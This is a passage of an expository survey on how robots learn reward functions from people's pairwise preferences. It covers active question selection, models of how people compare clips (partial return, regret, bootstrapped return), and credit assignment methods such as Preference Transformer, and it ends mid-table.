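Two trajectories that are not identical can still be too similar to judge. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the preferred one. Volume removal can lead the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but people can't see the difference between the two speeds.

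### Information gain

*Information gain* measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights. Bıyık and colleagues write it as a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the weights are w)

H is *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability in bits. An answer equally likely to be A or B has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with an 88% chance of being A has an entropy of 0.53 bits. The first term is high when the robot cannot predict the answer, and the second is high when even a person with known weights would be unsure which to choose. For identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For the detour and the direct path, the gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits.

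The second term makes information gain higher for questions that people can answer. Making the detour longer and the direct path closer nearly doubles the gain, because a cautious person and a hasty person would each find the choice easy, and the only uncertainty is which of them is answering.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on 100 simulated people in each of four tasks, and information gain led to faster learning in all four. They then tested both scores on real people, 15 in simulated driving and object-tossing tasks and 12 with a real Fetch robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen with each score, in random order and without knowing which score had been used. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it had been to choose.

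Participants found the information gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, although this difference was significant only in the two simulated tasks. At the end of those two tasks, they watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one for the reward learned with information gain. The researchers did not run this test on the real arm, because planning its motion would have taken too long.

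"Easy" here refers to the choice model's prediction, which is based only on the difference in total reward. Two trajectories with very different rewards can still be hard for a person to compare if they differ in many ways at once. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of the person.

The robot can also use this calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, such as for the person's time, the robot subtracts it from the question's information gain. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the robot should stop once the result is negative for every remaining question.

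### Asking in batches

Bıyık and Sadigh found that choosing questions one at a time took an average of 79 to 189 seconds per question in five simulated tasks. They reduced this to between four and six seconds by choosing ten questions at a time. Some of the reduction came from having the batch methods pick from 500,000 pairs generated in advance instead of searching for new trajectories.

The ten highest-scoring pairs are often near copies of each other, so a batch also needs variety. The most successful of the four methods that Bıyık and Sadigh tried starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs. It finds the two most similar pairs, discards the less informative one, and repeats this until ten remain. In any such batch, the first answer cannot influence the other nine questions, so choosing questions one at a time took fewer answers to reach the same accuracy on a simple test system.

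### Changing the scene as well as the motion

Even the best pair in a given scene may reveal little about a person's preferences. If no laptop is near the arm's route, someone who worries about laptops and someone who doesn't will want the same path. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also letting the algorithm rearrange a simulated scene.

CRED draws many sets of weights from the belief, keeps a few that differ strongly, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then scores every pair of trajectories by information gain. An outer search repeats the process in different scenes, using the scores so far to decide which scene to try next. In a coffee delivery task, for instance, the search can move the laptop, phone and fruit around the table until two plausible sets of weights lead to clearly different paths.

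Tung and colleagues tested CRED on ten simulated users in each of three tasks. After the last question, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.98 for the coffee delivery and 0.91 for choosing a delivery route through streets. Removing either the planned trajectories or the scene changes made learning slower or less accurate.

In another study, 25 people answered six questions per method in each of two tasks. One alternative method used information gain to choose among random motions in random scenes. The other kept the scene fixed and followed the robot's current average estimate of the weights, with some random deviations. The table gives the median results.

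| | CRED | Random motions and scenes | Average estimate, fixed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, coffee delivery | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, street delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except that it did not significantly beat the method using random motions and scenes on the accuracy of the coffee delivery reward. The random method ranked candidate pairs with the same score as CRED, so the quality of the candidates seems to matter as well as the score. However, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so the study shows how well CRED recovers a clear preference that someone has been given. People may have vaguer preferences of their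 own, and may answer differently about an imagined table than about their own.

### Active questions for neural rewards

Computing information gain requires many samples from the belief, which is manageable for a handful of weights. A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, and sampling plausible values for all of them takes a lot of computation, so researchers have usually asked about the pairs on which a few separately trained networks disagree most.

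Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the number of values that the robot has to be uncertain about. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on a small set of answers and records the main directions in which its parameters move. From then on, it changes the parameters only along these directions:

network parameters = starting parameters + A × z

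Here z is a list of 200 numbers, and the fixed matrix A converts them into changes to the whole network. The belief covers only z, and the method updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter uses only the newest answer, while the competing methods retrain on all the earlier answers. Drawing 100 plausible networks from this belief then takes little compute.

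Zhou and Biyik tested the method with 60 questions in each of 12 simulated tasks, including walking, navigating mazes and twirling a pen with a robot hand. Averaged over the tasks, it predicted new answers at least as well as four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as training five separate networks. Of the scoring rules they compared, only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five methods, so choosing questions with a poor rule can be worse than choosing them at random.

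Simulated people answered the questions in these main experiments. When Zhou and Biyik used a crowd of real people instead, none of the methods predicted the answers well, and Zhou and Biyik attributed this to disagreements within the crowd. Better reward learning also did not clearly produce better behaviour, since policies trained on the rewards from all the active methods performed about equally well.

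*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses clips by how they look instead of by the robot's uncertainty. It keeps the pairs in which the robot's hand moves around most, then picks those in which the hand's direction of movement differs most between the two clips. Together with a new exploration method, this rule raised the average success rate on six simulated tasks from 54% to 97%. The rule is meant to make clips easier for people to compare, but the experiments cannot show whether it does, because all the answers came from a program that had access to the true reward and could compare any pair easily.

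### How it feels to answer the questions

A robot can learn efficiently from someone who feels they are making no progress. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied this with 14 people, who taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express emotions through gestures. In each task, participants spent five minutes with each of three methods, repeatedly ranking three behaviours.

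The first method chooses behaviours by information gain. The second, CMA-ES, samples behaviours around a current best guess and moves that guess towards the ones the person ranks highly. The third, CMA-ES-IG, samples the same way but shows only behaviours that differ clearly from each other.

| | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
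| Robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Overall ranking (0 worst, 2 best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

Participants ranked information gain last overall, although they found it slightly easier to use than CMA-ES. CMA-ES-IG did significantly better than both on the overall ranking and on how much the robot seemed to adapt.

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why a robot that chooses comparisons by information gain can seem not to improve. Information gain favours behaviours that the robot expects the person to like equally, since only the person's answer can show which they prefer. These are rarely the behaviours they would like most. As the robot's estimate improves, it keeps showing mediocre options, so the person cannot see that it has learned anything. In the coffee example, the arm might know almost exactly how to balance length against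 closeness and still ask the person to choose between a very long detour and a path right past their face.

In simulations, information gain learned the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with four or eight features, but less accurately with 16 or 32. A designer with a small set of features may therefore have to choose between faster learning and a better experience for the user. Showing the robot's current best trajectory alongside the questions might help, but participants in the 2024 study ranked information gain last even though the interface had a button for this.

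### Pairs that reveal the decisive part

None of these scores directly measures how easy a pair makes it to find the decisive part. Suppose the arm can perform each stage of its task (the lift, the pass and the set-down) either carefully or carelessly. Only one stage matters to the person, and the robot assigns each stage the same probability of being that one. Care in that stage is worth 4 units of reward, and care in the other two is worth nothing.

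| Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Chance of choosing A if only the lift, pass or set-down matters | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout | Careless throughout | 98%, 98%, 98% | 0 bits |
| Careful pass, rest the same as B | Careless pass | 50%, 98%, 50% | 0.21 bits |
| Careful pass, careless set-down | Careless pass, careful set-down | 50%, 98%, 2% | 0.58 bits |

The first pair is the easiest to answer, but the answer doesn't show which stage mattered. In the second, the paths differ only during the pass, so any real preference must be about the pass. A person who doesn't care about the pass has to guess, unless they can answer "about equal."

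Information gain favours the third pair, in which one stage favours A and another favours B. But the robot can interpret the answer correctly only if its assumptions are right. If the person chose B because the arm made an alarming noise during the lift, and the robot doesn't measure noise, it would wrongly conclude that the set-down mattered. In the second pair, both lifts are the same, so a noise there could not favour either trajectory. A pair that differs in only one stretch therefore shows which part of the trajectory contains the reason for the choice, even when the robot has no feature for that reason.

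The robot can make these calculations only if its reward function treats the stages separately, as Jain and colleagues' did, instead of adding up each feature over the whole path.

Bıyık and colleagues tried something similar for features, adding a term to the selection objective that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than any other, because people may find such questions easier to interpret. If two trajectories differ only in tilt, a person's choice between them can show that tilt mattered, but not when in the trajectory it mattered. Merker and colleagues also choose questions by feature, focusing on features that earlier teaching neglected.

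Methods that make trajectories easy to tell apart can make it harder to isolate one stretch of the motion. CRED plans each path from start to finish for a different set of weights, and SENIOR selects clips that move in different directions, so neither is designed to keep the rest of the motion the same. Isolating one stretch is also physically difficult. To pass the person at a different height, the arm has to reach that height and leave it afterwards, so changing the pass tends to change the lift and the set-down too.

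## What people judge when they compare two clips

If two clips differ in only one stretch, the reason for a viewer's choice lies in that stretch, provided the viewer judges only what they see. But they may also judge what they expect to happen next. Suppose a clip ends with the coffee-carrying arm swinging towards the person in the chair, just before the mug gets close. Most viewers would reject the clip because of what seems about to happen, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. A reward function learned only from what the clip shows might then penalize something harmless, such as the speed of the lift.

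The reward function a robot learns therefore depends on what researchers assume people compare. Most keep the standard choice formula but disagree about which quantity to put into it.

### Partial return and regret

The usual assumption is that people compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip:

partial return = reward at step 1 + reward at step 2 + … + reward at the last step

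This sum replaces R in the standard choice formula. Every moment in the clip therefore counts equally, and nothing outside it counts. Some other methods drop the assumption of equal weight.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The scrape reduces the second clip's reward, while the first clip ends before the crash can reduce its own. The first clip therefore has the higher partial return, but most people would probably choose the second.

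Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret* instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Calculating it requires the *value* of a state, the most reward the robot can still collect from there until the task ends. If every action has a predictable result, the formula is:

regret = value of the first state − (partial return + value of the last state)

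The first term is the best total the robot could have achieved when the clip began. The part in brackets is the best total it can still achieve after what it did in the clip. Regret is zero if every action was the best available, and positive otherwise. The choice formula stays the same, except that lower regret is better:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward at every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips, each two steps long, start five steps from the goal. In clip A the robot walks towards the goal and ends three steps from it. In clip B it walks away and ends seven steps from the goal.

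| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the last state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

People choose clip A 98% of the time if they compare regret, but 50% of the time if they compare partial return.

The two assumptions give the same predictions when both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, because no future is left to judge. The difference therefore did not matter for the complete coffee-carrying paths, but it does for the short clips that people usually see when researchers train neural rewards.

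When actions have uncertain results, Knox and colleagues use a more general formula for regret that excludes the effect of luck. At each step, it compares the value of the current state with the total reward the robot could expect after taking its chosen action. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision, so the regret is positive. People could reasonably judge such a clip by its partial return or by its regret, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training or interface design could influence which they use.

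### What choices cannot reveal

If people compare partial return, their choices leave out some information that a robot needs. Suppose the reward for each step in the example were +1 instead of −1. Both partial returns would change from −2 to +2, and the difference between them would still be zero. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the partial returns of any two clips of equal length by the same amount, so a person who compares partial return would make the same choices as before. But a robot that gets +1 per step would do best by never reaching the goal, because every extra step adds reward.

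This is harmless if all trajectories are the same length, since the constant then adds the same amount to each. It causes trouble in tasks that end when the robot succeeds or fails. Knox and colleagues point out that researchers often give tasks a fixed length or normalise the learned rewards, which hides the problem, and that they do not discuss what these fixes assume about the person's goals.

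Comparisons based on partial return can also fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a robot can either play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should take it. If the possible gain were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5, and the robot should play safe. In both cases, a person who always chooses the clip with the higher partial return prefers the gain to playing safe and playing safe to the loss, so the robot cannot learn from their answers whether to gamble.

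Mistakes can help here, because the choice formula predicts more of them when two options are closer in reward. The robot could use how often people make mistakes to estimate the size of the gain. But the estimate is right only if people make mistakes as the formula predicts.

Regret avoids both problems. If every step earned +1, walking away from the goal would be the better decision, so the person's choices would change. In the gambling example, a person who compares regret approves of the gamble when the possible gain is 11, even if they see the robot lose, and disapproves when it is 9.

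Knox and colleagues proved that regret is *identifiable*, meaning that a person's choices are enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the person's own. Clips with zero regret rank highest, and they contain all the optimal actions and no others. Any reward function that reproduces the person's ranking must therefore make the same actions optimal.

The proof assumes unlimited answers about every pair of clips of a given length, and a learning algorithm that can consider any reward function. It also assumes that the person chooses the clip with lower regret more than half the time, and is equally likely to choose either when the regrets are equal. This last assumption is the most demanding, because it requires people to recognise optimal behaviour. Someone watching an arm with seven joints may not know whether a raised elbow is a wasted movement or the only way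 around an obstacle.

### A test with people

To find out which quantity better predicts real choices, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 units for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the task. It lost 1 unit for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Some squares also held a coin, which added 1 unit, or a roadblock, which subtracted 1.

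The participants, recruited online, first learned these rewards as amounts of money and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at least once, hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences.

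The researchers used cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, to measure how well each assumption predicted these preferences. On answers held back from fitting, the loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the actual answers got a typical probability of about 56% from the model based on regret and about 54% from the one based on partial return. Regret did better, but neither predicted individual choices well. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the two assumptions lead to opposite predictions, so the difference could be smaller for ordinary pairs.

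A more direct test supports the idea that people consider what comes after a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more between the first state and the last. The correlation was moderate (about 0.3) but highly significant.

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the answers and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is as good as random driving and 1 is optimal. With 181 or more answers, both assumptions always led to policies that scored above 0.9. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret assumption led to such policies more often.

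These results include extra data that the researchers collected to help partial return. With only the first 1,437 answers, the policy based on partial return scored −12.7, while the one based on regret scored 0.999. The most important additions were pairs in which one clip reached the end of the task early. Such a clip contains fewer moves, so adding a constant to the reward for every move changes the two clips' totals by different amounts. Removing just these pairs brought the score for partial return back to −12.7. The gap between the policies therefore reflects the difficulty of learning this constant without such pairs much more than the small difference in how well the two assumptions predict people's choices.

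The fix also assumes people assign no reward to the time after a task ends. That might be wrong if, for example, finishing early lets the van start another delivery.

Using regret takes more computation, because the value of a state depends on the reward function the algorithm is still learning. In principle, the algorithm has to work out the best behaviour again for every candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing 70 policies in advance and recording the features each would collect from every square. They could then quickly estimate a square's value under any candidate reward weights from the policies that scored best. Preparing a useful set of policies would be harder for a robot arm, which has far more states and movements.

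The study is far from household robotics in other ways. The van's moves had predictable results, and six features described the reward completely. The participants applied rewards the researchers had taught them, so the study shows how people turn a known goal into choices, not how they judge a robot when their own wishes are vague.

### When people expect the wrong thing

Regret depends on the true value of each state, so a robot that uses it has to assume that people know what the robot can do. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy replace the true value with the person's own estimate, which may be wrong. They call the resulting quantity *bootstrapped return*:

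bootstrapped return = partial return + the person's estimate of the reward still to come

In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. Suppose a person mistakenly believes that the robot can leave through the left edge and reappear on the right, next to the treasure. They will prefer a clip in which it heads left. A robot that knows the left edge is a dead end, and assumes people choose by regret, will wrongly infer that the person places a high reward on the left edge itself. It may then go there instead of to the treasure.

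A robot that assumes bootstrapped return learns two functions from the choices, one for reward and one for the person's expectations. It can attribute the choice to a high expectation at the left edge and still learn that only the treasure is rewarding. When it plans a route, it uses the learned reward with its own map and ignores the person's expectations.

Marklund and Van Roy prove an *alignment theorem* that says when this separation works. It rests on two assumptions:

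- A reward function can describe the person's preferences between possible long-run futures.
- The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They imagine these futures in a consistent way, and believe that what happens in a clip has no permanent effect on how often the robot visits each state.

Under these assumptions, some reward function and set of expectations together fit all the person's preferences between clips. In any such pair, the reward function also correctly describes their preferences between long-run futures, even if their beliefs about the robot and its surroundings are completely wrong. However, the assumption about permanent effects may not hold for a task in which one mistake, such as breaking the only mug, changes everything that follows.

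The researchers tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. Only one believed the robot could pass through walls. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than a household user would answer. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the simulated person's expectations were then the same for both and cancelled out. For the coffee-carrying arm, the two clips would show different ways of passing the person but end with the arm and the mug in the same position.

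Bootstrapped return is also a safer assumption when the designer is unsure how people judge clips. If people compare partial return, the robot can learn that their expectations are zero everywhere and still recover the right reward. Assuming partial return does not generally work when people compare bootstrapped return. No method in Marklund and Van Roy's analysis reliably recovers the reward if people compare regret and have wrong beliefs about how the robot moves.

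The delivery data provide some evidence about which quantity people use. Knox and colleagues fitted a formula with separate weights for the value of the first state, the reward within the clip and the value of the last state. The table compares the fitted weights with those implied by each assumption.

| | Value of first state | Reward within clip | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
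| Bootstrapped return, with correct expectations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the van's end point almost as much weight as what happened along the way. The weight they gave its starting point was about halfway between the weights that bootstrapped return and regret assign to it. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from the answers, regret did at least as well as a version of bootstrapped return that used the true values. But they had taught the participants how the van moved, so they could not test whether bootstrapped return helps when people's beliefs are wrong.

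### Judging the robot by how it is behaving now

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object to explaining people's choices by regret, because even someone who understands the robot's surroundings may not know the best way for it to continue. They assume instead that people add up the reward so far and roughly estimate how much more will follow if the robot keeps following its current policy.

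In the example with the goal, the robot in clip B could still turn around, so the value of its last state is −7. A person who expects it to keep walking away would judge the clip more harshly. Similarly, if the coffee arm is heading for someone's face but could still swerve, regret includes only the reward lost by having to swerve, even though a person watching might reasonably expect the arm to keep going.

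SP3O uses people's choices to improve the robot's policy directly, without learning a reward function first. Assmus and colleagues also analysed how long the clips should be. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a policy is stays below:

1 / (1 − γ) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L − 1) × ν

Here L is the number of steps in a clip, N is the total number of steps people watch, and ν is the largest possible error in their estimate of what follows the clip. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Longer clips increase the first term because people can judge fewer of them in the same viewing time, but they shrink the second term because people see more of the behaviour and rely less on their estimate. If γ is 0.99, the error in that estimate counts at 96% of its full size for a five-step clip and 61% for a 50-step clip.

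In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with the amount of behaviour available for judging, as the formula suggests. On three simulated robots, SP3O with at least one of the tested clip lengths beat three methods that compare whole trajectories when the tasks were longest. A program generated all the preferences from the true reward, with 50 answers for every pair. At the standard budget, a training run that cuts 1,000-step trajectories into 40-step clips uses more than five million answers. The experiments therefore don't show that real people judge robots the way SP3O assumes, or that they could supply enough answers.

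### Changing how people answer

Instead of looking for a formula that matches people's choices, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices match the formula. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They wanted to change how people turned their goals into answers without changing the goals themselves. They used the delivery grid again and tried three approaches:

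- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling participants to use the number. This requires the true reward function, so it only works as a proof of concept.
- They taught participants to calculate partial return or the quantities behind regret, and to choose accordingly, with practice questions and feedback.
- They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

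The table shows how often people's answers matched partial return or regret. In each cell, the first figure is for a control group and the second is for a group that the researchers tried to steer towards that quantity.

| | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same task | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new task | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
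| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

All the increases were statistically significant. In every control group, the answers matched regret more often than partial return, which agrees with the earlier delivery study. But in all the experiments except the one that displayed the numbers, both clips in a pair started in the same place and moves had predictable results. Under those conditions, regret and bootstrapped return with correct expectations predict the same choices. The controls therefore provide more evidence that people think about what comes next, but they don't show whether people use regret or bootstrapped return.

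In the new task, participants guided a spaceship, and the rewards were different. Those trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return, and were less confident in their calculations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that learning a difficult rule and then a second task tired these participants out.

The researchers also tested reworded questions on a grid where tunnels sent the van to random places. Asking about decision-making did not significantly increase agreement with regret. They intended another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to draw attention to the clip's outcome and the van's prospects at the end, but it shifted answers significantly towards regret. Designers would therefore need to test a new wording before relying on it.

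Answers that fit the assumed formula better usually led to better learned rewards, although the researchers judged this from graphs without a statistical test, and most groups had only nine or ten people. The main exception was training on partial return in the original task, where people followed the rule more closely but the learned rewards often led to poor behaviour. The data contained too few clips that ended early at the destination or at a sheep, so the missing constant was a problem again. Adding 50 artificial answers about clips that reached the destination early improved the results.

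Oddly, an algorithm that assumed people judge by partial return learned better rewards from people trained to judge by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest an explanation from later work by Knox's group. When people compare regret, such an algorithm can end up learning how good each action is compared with the best one available. A robot can behave well by following these scores, even though they are not the person's reward. But the best action depends on the surroundings, so the scores may be wrong once someone moves the furniture.

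Participants also rated how much they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). In the original task, the average rating was 6.3 among those trained on regret and 4.2 among those trained on partial return. People trained on partial return were explicitly told that the van's chance of scoring more later was not a reason to choose a path. Someone who applied that rule to the coffee-carrying arm would have to ignore that it was about to swing into a person's face, so the robot could learn about the danger only from clips that showed the mug getting close.

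## Working out from choices alone which part of a trajectory mattered

Suppose a person compares two trajectories of the coffee-carrying arm, each with a lift, a pass by the person and a set-down. A has speeds of 3, 1 and 3 in these parts, and B has speeds of 1, 3 and 1. The person chooses A because they care only that the arm goes past them slowly.

A robot that adds up speed over the whole trajectory gets 7 for A and 5 for B. Suppose the weight on speed can only be +1 (faster is better) or −1 (slower is better), and the robot starts by giving each a probability of 1/2. The choice model gives A an 88% chance of being picked if the weight is +1 and a 12% chance if it is −1. After the person picks A, the robot therefore gives a probability of 0.88 to faster being better. This is the opposite of what the person wants, because they picked A for its slow pass, while its higher total came from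 the fast lift and set-down.

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which moments of a trajectory led to the judgement of the whole. Jeon and colleagues also use the term for feedback in which the person points to a stretch of the trajectory. Shorter clips leave fewer moments to choose from, but people judge them partly by what they expect to happen next. Simulated answers based on the summed reward of short clips therefore match human judgements poorly, which is why *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories.

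### Treating the decisive part as unknown

The robot could instead assume that one part decided the choice and admit that it does not know which. If z stands for the decisive part and all three parts are equally likely, the choice model becomes an average:

P(A over B) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−w × (speed of A in part z − speed of B in part z)))

| Decisive part | Speed of A | Speed of B | Chance of choosing A if faster is better | Chance of choosing A if slower is better |
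|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Pass | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Set-down | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Bayes' rule now gives a belief of 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.37) = 0.63 that faster is better. The robot still favors the wrong answer, because two of the three parts support that answer, but it is much less certain.

Asking about more pairs like A and B would not correct the mistake. If the same part decides every time, many such answers still leave three equally good explanations: the person likes a fast lift, a fast set-down or a slow pass. In two of the three, the person prefers faster motion, so the belief that faster is better levels off at 2/3. The robot that adds up speed does worse, because a second such answer raises its belief from 0.88 to 0.98.

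A different pair of trajectories can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the person twice prefers a trajectory with speeds of 1, 1 and 1 to one with speeds of 1, 3 and 1. The two trajectories differ only during the pass, so someone who cares about the lift or the set-down would have to guess. The next table gives the product of the probabilities of all three answers, again assuming the same part decides each time.

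| Decisive part | Probability of the three answers if faster is better | Probability of the three answers if slower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03 |
| Pass | 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.002 | 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.68 |
| Set-down | 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The robot's probability that slower is better is now 63%, and its probability that the pass is the decisive part has risen from 33% to 58%.

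The assumption that the same part decides every time matters. If the decisive part could change from one question to the next, the belief that slower is better would still be 0.63 after these three answers, but the robot could not predict which part would decide the next one. More pairs like A and B would then mislead the robot, and after ten of them it would be over 99% sure that faster is better.

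This calculation is easy with three parts and one feature, but a real clip may have a hundred steps, nobody has divided it into stages, and the reward function is often a neural network. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to have a network learn how much each step counts.

### Rewards that depend on what happened earlier

One reason it is hard to credit single moments is that a moment's value can depend on what came before it. Setting down the mug is worth a lot if there is still coffee in it. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, gave the reward function a memory to handle such cases. They used *multiple instance learning*, a branch of machine learning in which each label belongs to a whole bag of items and the algorithm has to work out what each item contributed. Here the bag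 is a trajectory, the items are its steps, and the label is a score for the whole trajectory:

score = sum over steps of R(state, action, h)

The *hidden state* h is a short list of numbers that the network updates at every step to carry information forward. Training adjusts the rewards and the hidden state together until the predicted scores match the true ones.

In one of five simulated tasks, an agent moved around a flat map with a treasure zone that gave no reward until the agent had collected a key from another zone. The recorded state contained only the agent's position, so two visits to the treasure could look identical but have different rewards. A network without memory predicted the scores with a mean squared error of 7.76. The best all-round version with memory had an error of 0.39, and its error on the rewards of single steps was about a tenth of the memoryless network's. When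 Early and colleagues plotted the hidden state, they found separate groups for agents with and without the key, although no label recorded whether the agent had it.

The method also tolerated wrong labels. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the scores between trajectories before this network did as badly as the memoryless one did with correct scores.

A network like this could learn that speed matters only once the arm has reached the person. But the network in these experiments learned from scores, which carry much more information than choices between two options and are harder for people to give. Programs provided all the scores. Early and colleagues suggest that the hidden state might also represent a viewer's mood or biases, but their tasks only tested whether it could track facts about the world, such as the time or the key.

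### Learning a weight for each step

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learned from choices between pairs. They kept the standard choice formula but replaced the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one:

R(clip) = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + w_H × r_H

Here H is the number of steps in the clip. The reward r at each step depends on everything that has happened in the clip so far. The weight w depends on the whole clip, including what comes later, since a viewer judges the clip after seeing all of it. (These step weights are different from reward weights, which apply to features.)

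The rewards and the step weights both come from a *transformer*, a kind of neural network that processes a sequence by computing how strongly each item relates to every other item. For each step, the network computes a set of *attention weights* that covers all the steps in the clip and adds up to 1. Averaging these sets gives the step weights. Training uses no labels for which steps are important. It only makes the observed choices more probable, and the network can do this by changing the rewards, the step weights or both.

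The researchers answered the questions themselves, giving 100 to 1,000 answers per dataset about clips of three seconds, or 100 steps. They then trained simulated robots on the learned rewards, using only recorded behaviour. The table shows average scores, which are success rates for the robot arms and scores relative to an expert for the other tasks.

| Reward used for training | Four-legged robot in a maze | Hopping and walking robots | Robot arm tasks |
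|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 49 | 84 | 75 |
| Network without memory, equal weights | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Network with memory, equal weights | 24 | 71 | 69 |
| True task reward | 59 | 84 | 79 |

The gain was large in the maze and small for the arms. Kim and colleagues plotted the network's weights over one successful and one failed clip from the maze. The weights spiked when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The researchers had made the choices themselves, under their own instructions to mark down robots that fell, so they were well placed to recognise the moments that had mattered to them. But they also knew what they hoped to see, and they judged the match by eye and did not measure how often it occurred. *PrefMMT* (2024), a later model with separate attention weights for states and actions, offers the same kind of evidence from example trajectories.

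Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the better scores are not evidence about attention either. They replaced the human answers with those of a program that summed the true reward, counting every step equally. Preference Transformer still scored 50 in the maze, against 26 for the memoryless network, although there was no uneven weighting to find. Kim and colleagues think that using the history of the clip produced better-shaped rewards. That could explain much of the advantage with human answers too.

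There is also a mathematical obstacle to reading the weights as a record of what mattered. The choice formula contains only the products of weights and rewards, so different combinations can predict the same answers. Suppose only the pass affects a clip's total, and consider two networks:

| | Lift | Pass | Set-down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in network 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| Rewards in network 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
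| Weights in network 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
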